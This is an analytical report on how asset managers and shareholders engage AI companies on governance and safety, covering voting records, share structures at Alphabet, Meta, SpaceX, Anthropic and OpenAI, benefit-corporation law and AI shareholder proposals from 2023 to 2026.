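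## What do the large asset managers ask of companies about AI?

The largest asset managers ask less of companies about AI than NBIM does. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street want boards to oversee the risks that matter to the business and to tell investors how they do it. They will discuss AI with a company that counts it among those risks, but they avoid telling the company what to do. In 2025 BlackRock opposed nearly all shareholder proposals with specific environmental or social requests, and Vanguard backed none in the US.

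### What the three index managers expect

BlackRock (2026) reports 2,373 meetings with 1,811 companies in 2025. It sorts them under five priorities: strategy, board quality, pay, climate and nature, and companies' effects on people. AI is not a separate priority, so an outsider cannot tell how many meetings covered it. However, in a January 2026 commentary, BlackRock names AI as one of the "mega forces" changing business and says it helps when executives explain how their plans have adapted.

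BlackRock describes one conversation about AI oversight in some detail. In November 2025 HubSpot, an American software company, asked for a meeting and explained how it had built AI governance into the work of its board and committees. BlackRock does not report asking HubSpot to change anything. It judges its meetings by whether they improve its understanding of a company or lead to better-informed votes, so it can count a meeting as successful even if the company changes nothing.

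Vanguard's *2025 Annual Report Investment Stewardship* gives a total of 1,542 engagements in 2025, but its headline figures do not separate out AI. The report mentions AI mainly as an emerging risk for boards to oversee and as a skill that boards lack. Directors in Australia and New Zealand told Vanguard that people with AI expertise were hard to recruit to boards because companies wanted them as executives. One case study covers Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based weapons detectors, but it concerns the company's accounting. Vanguard's funds voted for an audit committee member after Evolv published a fuller plan to fix its financial controls.

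According to State Street Investment Management's *Stewardship report 2025* (2026), State Street held more than 1,500 engagements, typically at the company's request. It concentrates on risks that companies themselves consider material. Similarly, it does not support a shareholder proposal on a topic that the company has not found material to its business, according to the Society for Corporate Governance (2026). It also rejects proposals that appear to impose changes to strategy or operations, such as more or less investment in certain products.

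An AI developer would find it hard to argue that AI is immaterial to its business, so the first test should block few proposals at these companies. The second is a much bigger obstacle, because State Street could easily regard a request to delay a model, or to move computing power from products to safety research, as a change to operations.

Outside Japan, BlackRock voted for three of 352 environmental and social shareholder proposals in 2025, all three about companies' political activities. Vanguard voted for none of 241 in the US. ESG Dive reported that technology companies had received proposals on AI disclosure and governance, so the proposals Vanguard didn't support included some on AI.

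### BlackRock's two votes at Alphabet

In June 2024 BlackRock voted for a shareholder proposal asking Alphabet for an independent assessment of how its AI-driven targeted advertising affects human rights. BlackRock supported it because the assessment would help investors judge how well Alphabet's own checks worked. BlackRock considered the risk material because AI-enabled advertising brings in about 85% of Alphabet's revenue, and breaking EU rules could cost the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

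A similar proposal came up in June 2025, and this time BlackRock voted against it, citing Alphabet's updated safety frameworks and its annual report on advertising safety. But the framework BlackRock cites, Google's Secure AI Framework, is mainly about protecting AI systems from attackers, and Alphabet wrote both documents itself. Neither replaces the independent assessment BlackRock had wanted a year earlier.

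The Canadian group SHARE filed the 2025 proposal, which won 14.3% of all votes and 37.7% of the independent vote. These figures come from *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, guidance by Makinde and Lee that SHARE published in February 2026.

In December 2025 Alphabet told BlackRock that its board had approved a new Risk and Compliance Committee. The committee could improve oversight of AI, but BlackRock does not claim to have asked for it.

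BlackRock's reasoning at Alphabet was typical. It opposed 349 environmental and social proposals in 2025, 246 of them at least partly because the company already had a process for the risk. That reason is sensible if the process works, but a company can run its process badly, and investors often propose outside assessments to check.

### Investors that ask for changes

SHARE advises investors and presses companies on their behalf for specific changes. After it met managers at Open Text, a Canadian software company, Open Text added oversight of AI risks to its audit committee's charter. Lightspeed, which sells payment and shop software, made a similar change to its committee charters. Open Text and another software company, Kinaxis, also strengthened their human rights policies to deal with possible harm from their AI systems.

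Makinde and Lee credit SHARE with contributing to these changes, which is plausible, though they don't compare these companies with ones that SHARE did not approach. The companies changed only the wording of charters and policies, which takes little effort, and none of them is a leading developer of AI models. A similar charter change would have mattered more for safety at Alphabet, but the board and NBIM opposed it.

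The main joint effort is the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which encourages companies to publish principles for the ethical use of AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social and environmental performance, convenes the coalition. In 2025 the coalition had 64 investors, including SHARE, and 14 civil society groups.

The coalition's 2025 progress report found "a clear uptick" in such disclosures, which correlated with its efforts. The correlation is weak evidence of the coalition's influence, because many companies were writing AI principles in those years anyway. Stronger evidence is that some companies acknowledged that the coalition had caused or sped up their decision to publish. Still, publishing principles is an easy standard to meet, because a company can promise safe and fair AI without saying what it would do if a test went badly.

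Few large investors seem to have written AI into their voting policies for 2026. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Policy Updates from Key Investors* (2026) highlights changes at six institutions, including Capital Group, T. Rowe Price and Goldman Sachs's asset management arm. Only the New York State Common Retirement Fund, a public pension fund, made a change that concerns AI, adding a policy on shareholder proposals about AI governance and the growth of data centres.

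### How many requests concern severe risk

SHARE's guidance, the most detailed list of requests here, suggests ten issues for investors to raise with companies. The table sorts them by subject.

| Subject | Number of issues | What SHARE suggests raising |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 2 | Public reporting on AI; lobbying on AI rules |
| Board oversight and controls | 5 | Board competence; risk management; recognised standards; audits; choice of AI suppliers |
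| Human rights | 3 | Checks for human rights harms; review by outside experts; ways for people to report harm and seek a remedy |
| Labour and energy | 0 | |
| Severe or catastrophic risk | 0 | |

The sorting is a little rough. The outside experts are meant to cover the environment as well as human rights, and Makinde and Lee discuss job losses and data centres' electricity use, though neither has its own entry among the ten. They also list "control of technologies" among the factors that could affect whole economies, which is about as close as they come to discussing catastrophic risk.

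The requests from BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street described here concern disclosure and board oversight, not severe risk. Among the investors covered so far, only NBIM specifically asks for extra controls on AI systems that could do particularly severe harm.

An investor that asks general questions about risk management and outside audits might still learn that a developer has no plan for handling a model that could help someone build a weapon. But the investor would have to know enough to ask about that danger, because the company could truthfully answer a general question by describing only its checks for bias and privacy.

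### Why an index manager gains little from stewardship

Law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that index fund managers have too little reason to spend money on stewardship, because they pay the whole cost while nearly all of the gain goes to their clients.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and an index manager's clients own 7% of it. The manager persuades the board to make a change that raises the company's value by 1%, or $10 billion. The clients gain $700 million. If the manager charges an annual fee of 0.05% of assets, it earns an extra $350,000 a year.

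If pressing the company and keeping the improvement in place cost $1 million a year, the clients would happily pay, but the manager would lose $650,000 a year by doing the work. At a company worth $10 billion, the same improvement would bring the manager only $3,500 a year, too little to fund many meetings.

Competition makes this worse, because rival index funds hold the same company and rise by the same amount without paying for the work. A manager that spends more on stewardship therefore doesn't beat its rivals' returns, and may have to charge higher fees.

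Bebchuk and Hirst also argue that managers have reasons to avoid confronting executives. Companies choose who runs their employees' retirement plans, and a manager that uses its power too forcefully may provoke politicians into restricting it. The fees at risk can easily exceed the gain from stewardship. If a public pension fund withdrew $10 billion because it disliked how the manager voted, the manager would lose $5 million a year at the same fee rate, and would need 14 successes like the one at the trillion-dollar company to make that up.

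BlackRock's staffing fits the argument. Its main stewardship team, which handles the index funds, has just over 60 people and voted at 12,389 companies in 2025. That is about 200 companies per person, in addition to attending meetings and writing reports.

Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, also law professors, reply in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance* (2020) that the largest managers gain more than this suggests because they hold so much. If BlackRock earned fees of 0.05% on all its $8.79 trillion of index equity, a 0.1% rise in the portfolio's value would bring in about $4.4 million a year. A manager can also write one policy, for example on independent directors, and apply it at thousands of companies for little extra cost.

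Reputation may also matter, since pension funds can choose a manager partly for its stewardship. BlackRock has stayed on the UK code's list for more than 15 years. Managers also oppose boards when they think returns are at stake. In January 2025 an activist investor nominated four directors at Air Products, an industrial gases company that had invested heavily in hydrogen. BlackRock supported one of them because he had experience deciding how to spend capital.

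Scale is a convincing reply for standard requests but less convincing for AI safety, because someone who learns to judge whether a developer has tested its models properly can use that skill at only a handful of companies. But those companies can be enormous. A 1% rise in the value of a $4 trillion company would bring the manager in the example $1.4 million a year, enough to hire several specialists.

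These calculations all assume that the change raises the company's value. If a developer delays a profitable model, its shares may fall, and the manager's fees with them. A universal owner might still gain through its other holdings. But BlackRock rejects that role and considers outcomes for whole economies and societies a matter for governments.

### What managers changed after February 2025

The SEC's February 2025 guidance made it riskier for large asset managers to press companies for changes. A manager that tells an AI developer it will vote against the audit committee chair unless the company publishes safety test results now risks losing its eligibility to file the short Schedule 13G form.

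The managers responded partly by choosing their words more carefully. BlackRock used to warn in its US voting policy that it "may vote against" directors, but since January 2026 it has written that it "may not support" them (Westcott, *BlackRock Publishes 2026 U.S. Benchmark Policy Updates*). It also says that it does not meet companies to change or influence control of them. Goldberg, Sasfai and colleagues, in *BlackRock Investment Stewardship’s Updated Guidelines*, find no significant change to BlackRock's core voting policies, so the softer wording alone should not make its voting more lenient.

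State Street went further by adding an appendix to its policy that sets out what its staff may discuss with US companies. Staff can describe what State Street considers good practice in board oversight, disclosure and shareholder protection. Georgeson, a firm that advises companies on shareholder votes, concludes that companies must now "drive the agenda". An AI developer that doesn't want to discuss severe risks can therefore use the meeting to discuss other topics.

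BlackRock was rejecting the great majority of environmental and social proposals before the guidance existed, so the guidance cannot explain most of its reluctance to back them. The company's figures imply that it supported about 5% of these proposals in 2023 and 4% in 2024. Support fell to less than 1% in 2025, and the guidance may have contributed to that drop.

Vanguard also reorganised, and since the start of 2026 two separate teams, each with its own policy, have voted on behalf of its internally managed index funds. *2026 Vanguard Policy Updates* (Chang, 2026) reports that both policies focus on materiality with renewed emphasis. A shareholder who wants Vanguard's support on an AI proposal now has to persuade two teams and might win over only one.

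### The campaign against joint engagement

Republican politicians have attacked investors for acting together, mostly over climate. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings and their membership of climate groups to limit coal production. State Street had left Climate Action 100+, the largest investor coalition on emissions, earlier that year, and BlackRock had moved its membership to its international arm.

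BlackRock did not take part in collaborative engagement in any market in 2025. It does not announce its votes before meetings, because it does not want to influence other investors. Even when it escalates a matter internally, it will not file a shareholder proposal, nominate a director or run a public campaign. An AI developer that refuses a request from BlackRock therefore risks an unfavourable vote and difficult meetings, but not a public campaign led by BlackRock.

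The pressure has also reached smaller groups, including As You Sow, a non-profit that files many environmental and social proposals and offers investors a voting policy. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) reports that As You Sow temporarily changed this policy to support management on every item at companies based or incorporated in Texas, to comply with a state law on voting advice. A court had blocked the law only for the two big proxy advisers that had sued. Investors who follow the policy would therefore have backed the board on any AI proposal at Tesla, whatever they thought of it.

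Shareholders filed 32% fewer environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, the lowest number in more than ten years. As You Sow blames new SEC guidance and political polarisation, and says investors have turned to private meetings instead. This shift is a problem for AI engagement because private meetings depend on the same large managers, whose votes give an investor's requests weight.

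### Letting clients choose how to vote

Client-directed voting could let clients bypass a cautious manager, but it has changed little so far. Clients who choose how to vote controlled about 11.5% of BlackRock's index equity at the end of 2025 and 10.5% six months later. In the 2025 US voting season, 82,000 fund shareholders took part in Vanguard's programme (Vanguard, 2025).

Most clients choose a ready-made policy rather than deciding each vote. BlackRock's eligible institutional clients can pick from 16 sets of guidelines written by three proxy advisers, or keep BlackRock's own. The choice can affect votes on AI, though not always in the way a client would expect. In 2026 Institutional Shareholder Services supported proposals at Alphabet and Meta on protecting the data used for AI, but opposed the Alphabet proposals on board oversight of AI and on misinformation, as Westcott reports.

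Since July 2024, BlackRock has run a separate climate stewardship programme for funds and clients that choose to put more pressure on companies over climate risk. The programme covers about $194 billion. BlackRock has no equivalent for AI. A pension fund that wants BlackRock to vote for stronger safety testing can write its own voting guidelines only if it has a segregated account, and someone would still have to file a proposal on the subject.

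## Who holds the votes at the listed AI developers?

Outside shareholders would lose a vote at most of the large listed AI developers even if they all voted the same way. Founders control a majority of the general vote at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic. A separate trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder. OpenAI has filed to list but is still private.

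### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon give every share one vote. Microsoft's largest holders are Vanguard, with roughly 9% of the shares, and BlackRock, with roughly 8%. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has a little under 10% of its votes, ahead of Vanguard with about 8% and BlackRock with about 7%.

Bezos has an advantage in a contested election, but he does not control the outcome. If holders of three quarters of Amazon's shares voted, and Bezos voted his 9% of all shares for the board's candidates, a challenger would need about 57% of the remaining votes. A campaign like Engine No. 1's could therefore win at either company, but it would need the support of the big index managers, which have shown little interest in asking AI developers for expensive changes.

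### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten and Class C shares carry none. Insiders hold almost all the Class B shares, which make up 6.9% of the stock but have 58.9% of the votes. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had 52.7% of the votes. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside holder, had 2.5%. Alphabet pays employees in Class C shares, so issuing new stock to them does not dilute the founders' control.

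At the June 2026 meeting, shareholders proposed that Alphabet move to one vote per share within seven years. The proposal won 31.1% and failed. Alphabet does not publish results by class, but it is possible to estimate what the other shareholders wanted:

1. Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes on the proposal, counting abstentions.
2. Page and Brin held 52.7% of the 14,181 million votes in existence, or about 7,470 million.
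3. If they cast all of those against the proposal, everyone else cast about 4,900 million.
4. The proposal received 3,847 million votes, which is about 79% of the votes from everyone else.

The 31.1% figure excludes 580 million "broker non-votes", which are shares whose owners gave their broker no instructions. A broker may vote such shares only on routine matters such as the choice of auditor. The meeting's 91.3% turnout includes them, so combining the two figures gives about 74%, which is too low.

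The analysis of Alphabet's filings gives a much higher estimate, 96%, because it removes every Class B vote and not just the founders'. Removing these 8,358 million votes leaves about 4,013 million, and the 3,847 million votes for the proposal are 96% of that. The method assumes that every Class B holder voted with the board. Other directors and executives probably did, but about 650 million Class B votes belong to people who are neither. The 96% figure is an upper limit, because support among Class A holders was lower if some of these people did not vote or supported the proposal.

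Both estimates show that a large majority of the other shareholders wanted equal votes. The assumption matters more for the executive pay plan, which won 81% of the vote. According to the analysis, estimated support without Class B votes was 41%, so most outside votes opposed the plan. But removing only the votes of directors and executives gives about 49%, which is too close to 50% to show whether most outside votes opposed it. Alphabet will not hold another vote on pay until 2029.

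Outside shareholders are far less united on AI. The most popular AI proposal on the same ballot won 12% of the vote, or an estimated 38% excluding Class B shares.

Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8% of the votes at Meta's 2026 meeting with less than 15% of the company's shares. If he opposed a proposal and every share voted, it would fail with 39% of the vote even if every other shareholder backed it. As at Alphabet, a fund has to estimate support among other shareholders unless the company agrees to disclose votes by share class, which NBIM backed.

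### SpaceX

Elon Musk has a majority of the votes at SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, because his shares carry extra voting power. He can therefore elect the whole board. SpaceX also limits shareholders' lawsuits.

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas changed its company law in 2025 in ways that favour boards. A listed Texas company may now require shareholders to own as much as 3% of its stock before they sue directors on its behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion. Texas also allows a listed company headquartered in the state to require anyone who makes a shareholder proposal to own at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, compared with the federal minimum of $2,000.

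SpaceX's own rules also require shareholders to take their claims against the company to private arbitration instead of court, and bar them from bringing class actions, in which one case covers everyone with the same complaint.

Suppose SpaceX hid a serious failure of one of xAI's models, the share price fell when the news came out, and an investor lost $3,000. Arbitrating that claim individually would probably cost more than the investor lost. In a class action, lawyers would combine thousands of such claims and pay the costs in return for part of any settlement. A pension fund that lost $50 million could afford its own arbitration, but the hearing would be private, so other investors might learn nothing about what xAI's managers knew. Delaware, by contrast, does not let a company stop shareholders from suing directors in the state's courts for breach of duty.

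A lawsuit is one of the few threats that work against a founder with a majority of the votes, and SpaceX has made that threat much weaker with these limits. Defenders of the limits argue, with some truth, that class actions mostly enrich lawyers and that current shareholders pay for the settlements.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes five classes of common stock:

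| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
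| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote decides most matters put to shareholders, including shareholder proposals, and elects three of the seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the trust elects the other four, one of them subject to an additional approval. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote and the trust's four seats are separate powers, but together they cover the entire board. According to the registration statement, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

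Outside shareholders have a say only when the founders are deadlocked. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders vote the Class F share as a group, and that if a majority of them cannot agree, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. If Class A holders backed a proposal by 60% to 40% during a deadlock, the Class F votes would split the same way and the proposal would pass.

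The founders' control does not depend on how much stock they own. Issuing more shares cannot dilute Class F, and the founders could keep control after giving away nearly all their other shares. Their control lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Class A holders would then control the general vote, but the board would split into three groups serving three-year terms. Outsiders might then need several annual meetings to replace the directors they elect, and the trust would still choose most of the directors.

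Two of Anthropic's biggest owners have no general vote. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all of it in Class N shares. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies also bought Class N shares in a $26 billion private sale at the same time. Class N shares generally become Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a pension fund that bought some of Amazon's stake would get votes. Those votes would come out of the 49.9% that all Class A holders share, so every other Class A holder would have slightly less.

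Business partners have other ways to apply pressure. Several supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts govern when it can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used these rights to influence the company. Still, Anthropic had roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, mostly for computing, so a supplier's threat to withhold capacity would be far more serious than a protest vote by a fund with 1% of Class A.

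The listing also reduced outside investors' say over the board. Before it, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director of their own, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The general vote now fills that seat and two others, so the founders decide who gets it.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees appoint their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. At the time of the listing, one seat was vacant and the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

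The trustees do not run the company or set its strategy. If they thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise the board and replace the directors they had chosen, but they could not block the release themselves. A vacant seat can also remove their majority on the board. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie.

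Under the trust's original terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could override the trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this as a safeguard for investors and explains that the required majority would rise over time. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they would not have counted towards that majority. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust.

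loops found no such power in the company's charter shortly before the listing. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes. Any power to dissolve the trust against its will therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

After the registration statement came out, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would give a purpose to the employees' Class E shares, which have no part in the general vote. An outside shareholder who thought the trustees were failing would then have to persuade the founders first. If the trustees insisted on a costly safety measure, public shareholders could not remove them for it, but the founders and staff might.

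### OpenAI before a listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (Associated Press, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Investors cannot yet buy its shares on an exchange, and its share structure could still change.

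The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI. It owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director, under an agreement with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trust does not appear to have an explicit power to halt releases.

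But many of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be checking their own decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces this conflict. Normally, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to stop the release.

The listing may put pressure on these arrangements. If OpenAI struggles to list at a good valuation, one person interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. Investors have some influence at that stage because they can refuse to buy. Investors in Anthropic's public offering did not use that influence to win control, and paid about $81 billion for shares with a minority of the votes.

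### What can a benefit corporation's shareholders sue for?

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

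Delaware's General Corporation Law lets shareholders sue to enforce this duty if, alone or together, they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, so even a modest pension fund could qualify. Listing opens these lawsuits to many more investors, since shareholders of a private company worth $1 trillion would need $20 billion of stock.

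Winning is much harder, because the law treats directors as having met their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision so poor that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors who read a warning about a dangerous model, questioned the testers and approved the release with an added filter would probably meet this standard, even if many experts would have waited. Shareholders would have a better case if the directors had never asked for the test results.

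Getting the balance wrong is not in itself bad faith unless the charter says so, which also makes it hard to make directors pay damages. People who own no shares cannot sue over the balance, even if the company's conduct harms them.

The same lenient test would apply if a shareholder claimed that a board had sacrificed too much profit by delaying a model. A board that wants to spend more on safety can therefore do so without much fear of losing in court. For long-run safety, this freedom may matter more than shareholders' right to sue.

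### Does insulation from shareholders make safety more likely?

Supporters of insulating developers from shareholder pressure argue that a developer will sometimes need to give up profit, and that shareholders may not let it. In its filing, Anthropic calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the company's structure could protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns, but points out that it concentrates authority in a small group.

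If Anthropic had one vote per share, Amazon and Google would start with about 28% of the votes between them. Both sell computing to Anthropic and compete with it in AI. The index managers would probably come next, and they have not asked developers to sacrifice revenue for safety. It is hard to see why these shareholders would protect an expensive safety programme better than the founders would.

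OpenAI's experience in November 2023 supports the worry about investors, who helped to reverse a decision that the board was legally entitled to make. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, so the episode was not a direct test of a safety decision.

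Critics of insulation reply that founders have financial interests too. Each Anthropic co-founder had about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. If they became less willing to pay for safety, outside shareholders could protest but not replace them. Mowshowitz already thinks the registration statement plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to accept real costs to reduce them.

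The trust is supposed to deal with that problem, but its success depends on who the trustees are, and the founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety, which seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds.

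Lichtenberg cites data from the finance scholar Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The share structure may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on control. High returns are also weak evidence of how carefully a company handled risks to other people.

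Insulating managers from outside shareholders probably does little harm to safety while those shareholders ask for so little. It would be more dangerous after a later failure, such as managers concealing a serious incident, when investors might agree that the leadership had to go but be unable to remove it. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, no separate body could replace the board either. Anthropic and OpenAI have such a body, so the argument for insulation is stronger there, provided that the body's members are independent and willing to act.

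NBIM favours putting an expiry date on the extra votes, which would keep the protection in a developer's early years and later restore the outside check. Anthropic's Class F share lapses only after most of the founders have left the company, which could be decades away.

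## What have shareholder proposals on AI asked for, and how have they fared?

Investors have filed dozens of shareholder proposals on AI since 2023, and none has won a majority. Most asked for reports on misinformation, data, human rights or the environment. None of the 2026 proposals appears to have concerned catastrophic risk, loss of control over AI systems or spending on safety. Founders' votes alone can defeat an AI proposal at Alphabet or Meta, but such proposals also fail at Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder has control.

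### From Microsoft in 2023 to the 2026 season

Arjuna Capital, a small American sustainable investing firm, led one of the first campaigns. It asked Microsoft for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, and the proposal won 21% of the vote at Microsoft's meeting on December 7, 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Arjuna then made similar requests to Meta and Alphabet.

In 2024 several proposals went to media companies such as Netflix and Paramount, probably because AI had been an issue in the previous year's strikes by actors and writers. In 2025 Tulipshare, an activist investor in London, asked Berkshire Hathaway to set up a committee of independent directors on AI risk, according to Insurance Journal (2025). *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and Walsh, 2026) counts 12 AI proposals in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. Support in 2026 ranged from 0% to 26%, with a median of about 10%.

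Most AI proposals go to Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Average support there fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

Most of that fall came between 2024 and 2025. Proposals that investors repeated in 2026 won about as much support as the year before. Support for a proposal about the data used to build AI went from 12.4% in 2025 to 12.3% in 2026 at Alphabet, and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. At Amazon, support for a proposal requesting a report on how data centres affect the company's climate goals fell from 20.1% to 18.4%.

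The 2026 average is lower mainly because two of the other proposals won almost no support. One asked Amazon to form an AI advisory council focused on workers, and it won 0.001%. Westcott records a floor proposal at Amazon, so the proposer probably raised this one during the meeting, after nearly everyone had voted. The other, about Alphabet's water use, won 1.5%. If Glass Lewis counted both, the average without them would have been about 9%.

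Microsoft holds its annual meeting in December, outside the main proxy season. In 2025, its shareholders gave 13.36% of their votes to a proposal for a report on data for AI, 8.75% to one on AI tools for oil and gas, and 0.69% to one on censorship in generative AI, according to Microsoft (2025). The data proposal had received over 36% a year earlier.

Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026) sets the meeting for December 8, so there is no 2026 result yet. The ballot includes a new version of the human rights proposal on customers' misuse of AI and cloud products, which won 26% of the vote in 2025. A Catholic order and 55 other shareholders filed it. Together they hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, compared with $80 million for the previous year's filers, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). That is still about 0.01% of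 the company.

### What the 2026 proposals asked for

The table sorts 15 proposals on AI or its data centres from the 2026 season, with shareholder support in brackets. It draws on Glass Lewis, Westcott and Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026).

| Subject | Number | What investors sought |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and energy | 3 | How Amazon (18.4%), Alphabet (7.4%) and Meta (6.9%) will meet climate goals as data centres grow |
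| Water | 2 | Reports from the data centre owner Digital Realty Trust (22.5%) and Alphabet (1.5%) |
| Data and privacy | 3 | Risks of misusing outside data at Alphabet (12.3%) and Meta (10.2%); Meta's use of chatbot conversations |
| Oversight | 2 | AI in the charter of Alphabet's audit committee (3.7%); Amazon's advisory council (0.001%) |
| Misinformation | 1 | Third-party assessment at Alphabet (9.3%) |
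| Surveillance and censorship | 1 | Report from Alphabet (6%) |
| Bias | 1 | Report from IBM (2.4%) |
| Jobs | 1 | Effects of AI and automation on Walmart's workers |
| Electricity costs | 1 | Report on data centre costs from Southern Company, a utility |
| Catastrophic risk, loss of control or safety spending | 0 | |

Nearly all of these proposals would have produced only a report. The data proposals at Alphabet and Meta, for example, asked the companies to assess the risks from "unethical or improper usage of external data" in building AI, and a company could comply fully without changing how it trains a model.

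The proposal on Alphabet's audit committee went further, since it would have given the committee an ongoing duty. SHARE argued that Alphabet had fallen behind Microsoft, Meta, Cisco and others that assign AI oversight to a board committee. It also objected that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the audit committee's responsibilities in October 2025. The proposal received less than a third of the support that the data report proposal did. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to override a board unless there is a clear problem, and that some may think audit committees already have too much to do.

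Zepralka and colleagues counted 20 proposals, on subjects including military uses of AI, automation and energy demand. They mention none about models that could cause mass deaths or escape their developers' control. Earlier seasons seem similar. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025) lists 13 subjects, of which weapons development is the closest to these risks.

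Investors have used the language of severe risk to describe misinformation. The shareholder proposal on misinformation at Alphabet cites a warning about "disinformation on a catastrophic scale", according to Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026). The proposal describes the danger of false videos on YouTube, which may well be serious but is a different problem from a model that helps someone build a weapon.

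The most likely reason for the gap is that religious orders, climate investors and conservative groups have mostly used their proposals to extend their existing causes to AI. No regular filer seems to have focused on catastrophic risk.

### Why support fell

The data proposal at Microsoft is the best test of the competing explanations because shareholders voted on much the same request twice, a year apart, and support fell by about 23 percentage points.

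NBIM and others attribute lower support to weaker proposals. That explains the 2026 results fairly well, since a couple of unpopular proposals pulled average support down, but it doesn't explain the results at Microsoft, where the request hardly changed.

A second explanation is that companies now disclose more, so investors have less to ask for. BlackRock gave this reason for changing its vote at Alphabet in 2025. But support for environmental and social proposals fell across the whole market. Westcott reports that Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the proxy adviser, backed 43% of these proposals in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Companies cannot have improved their reporting enough in one year to explain that drop.

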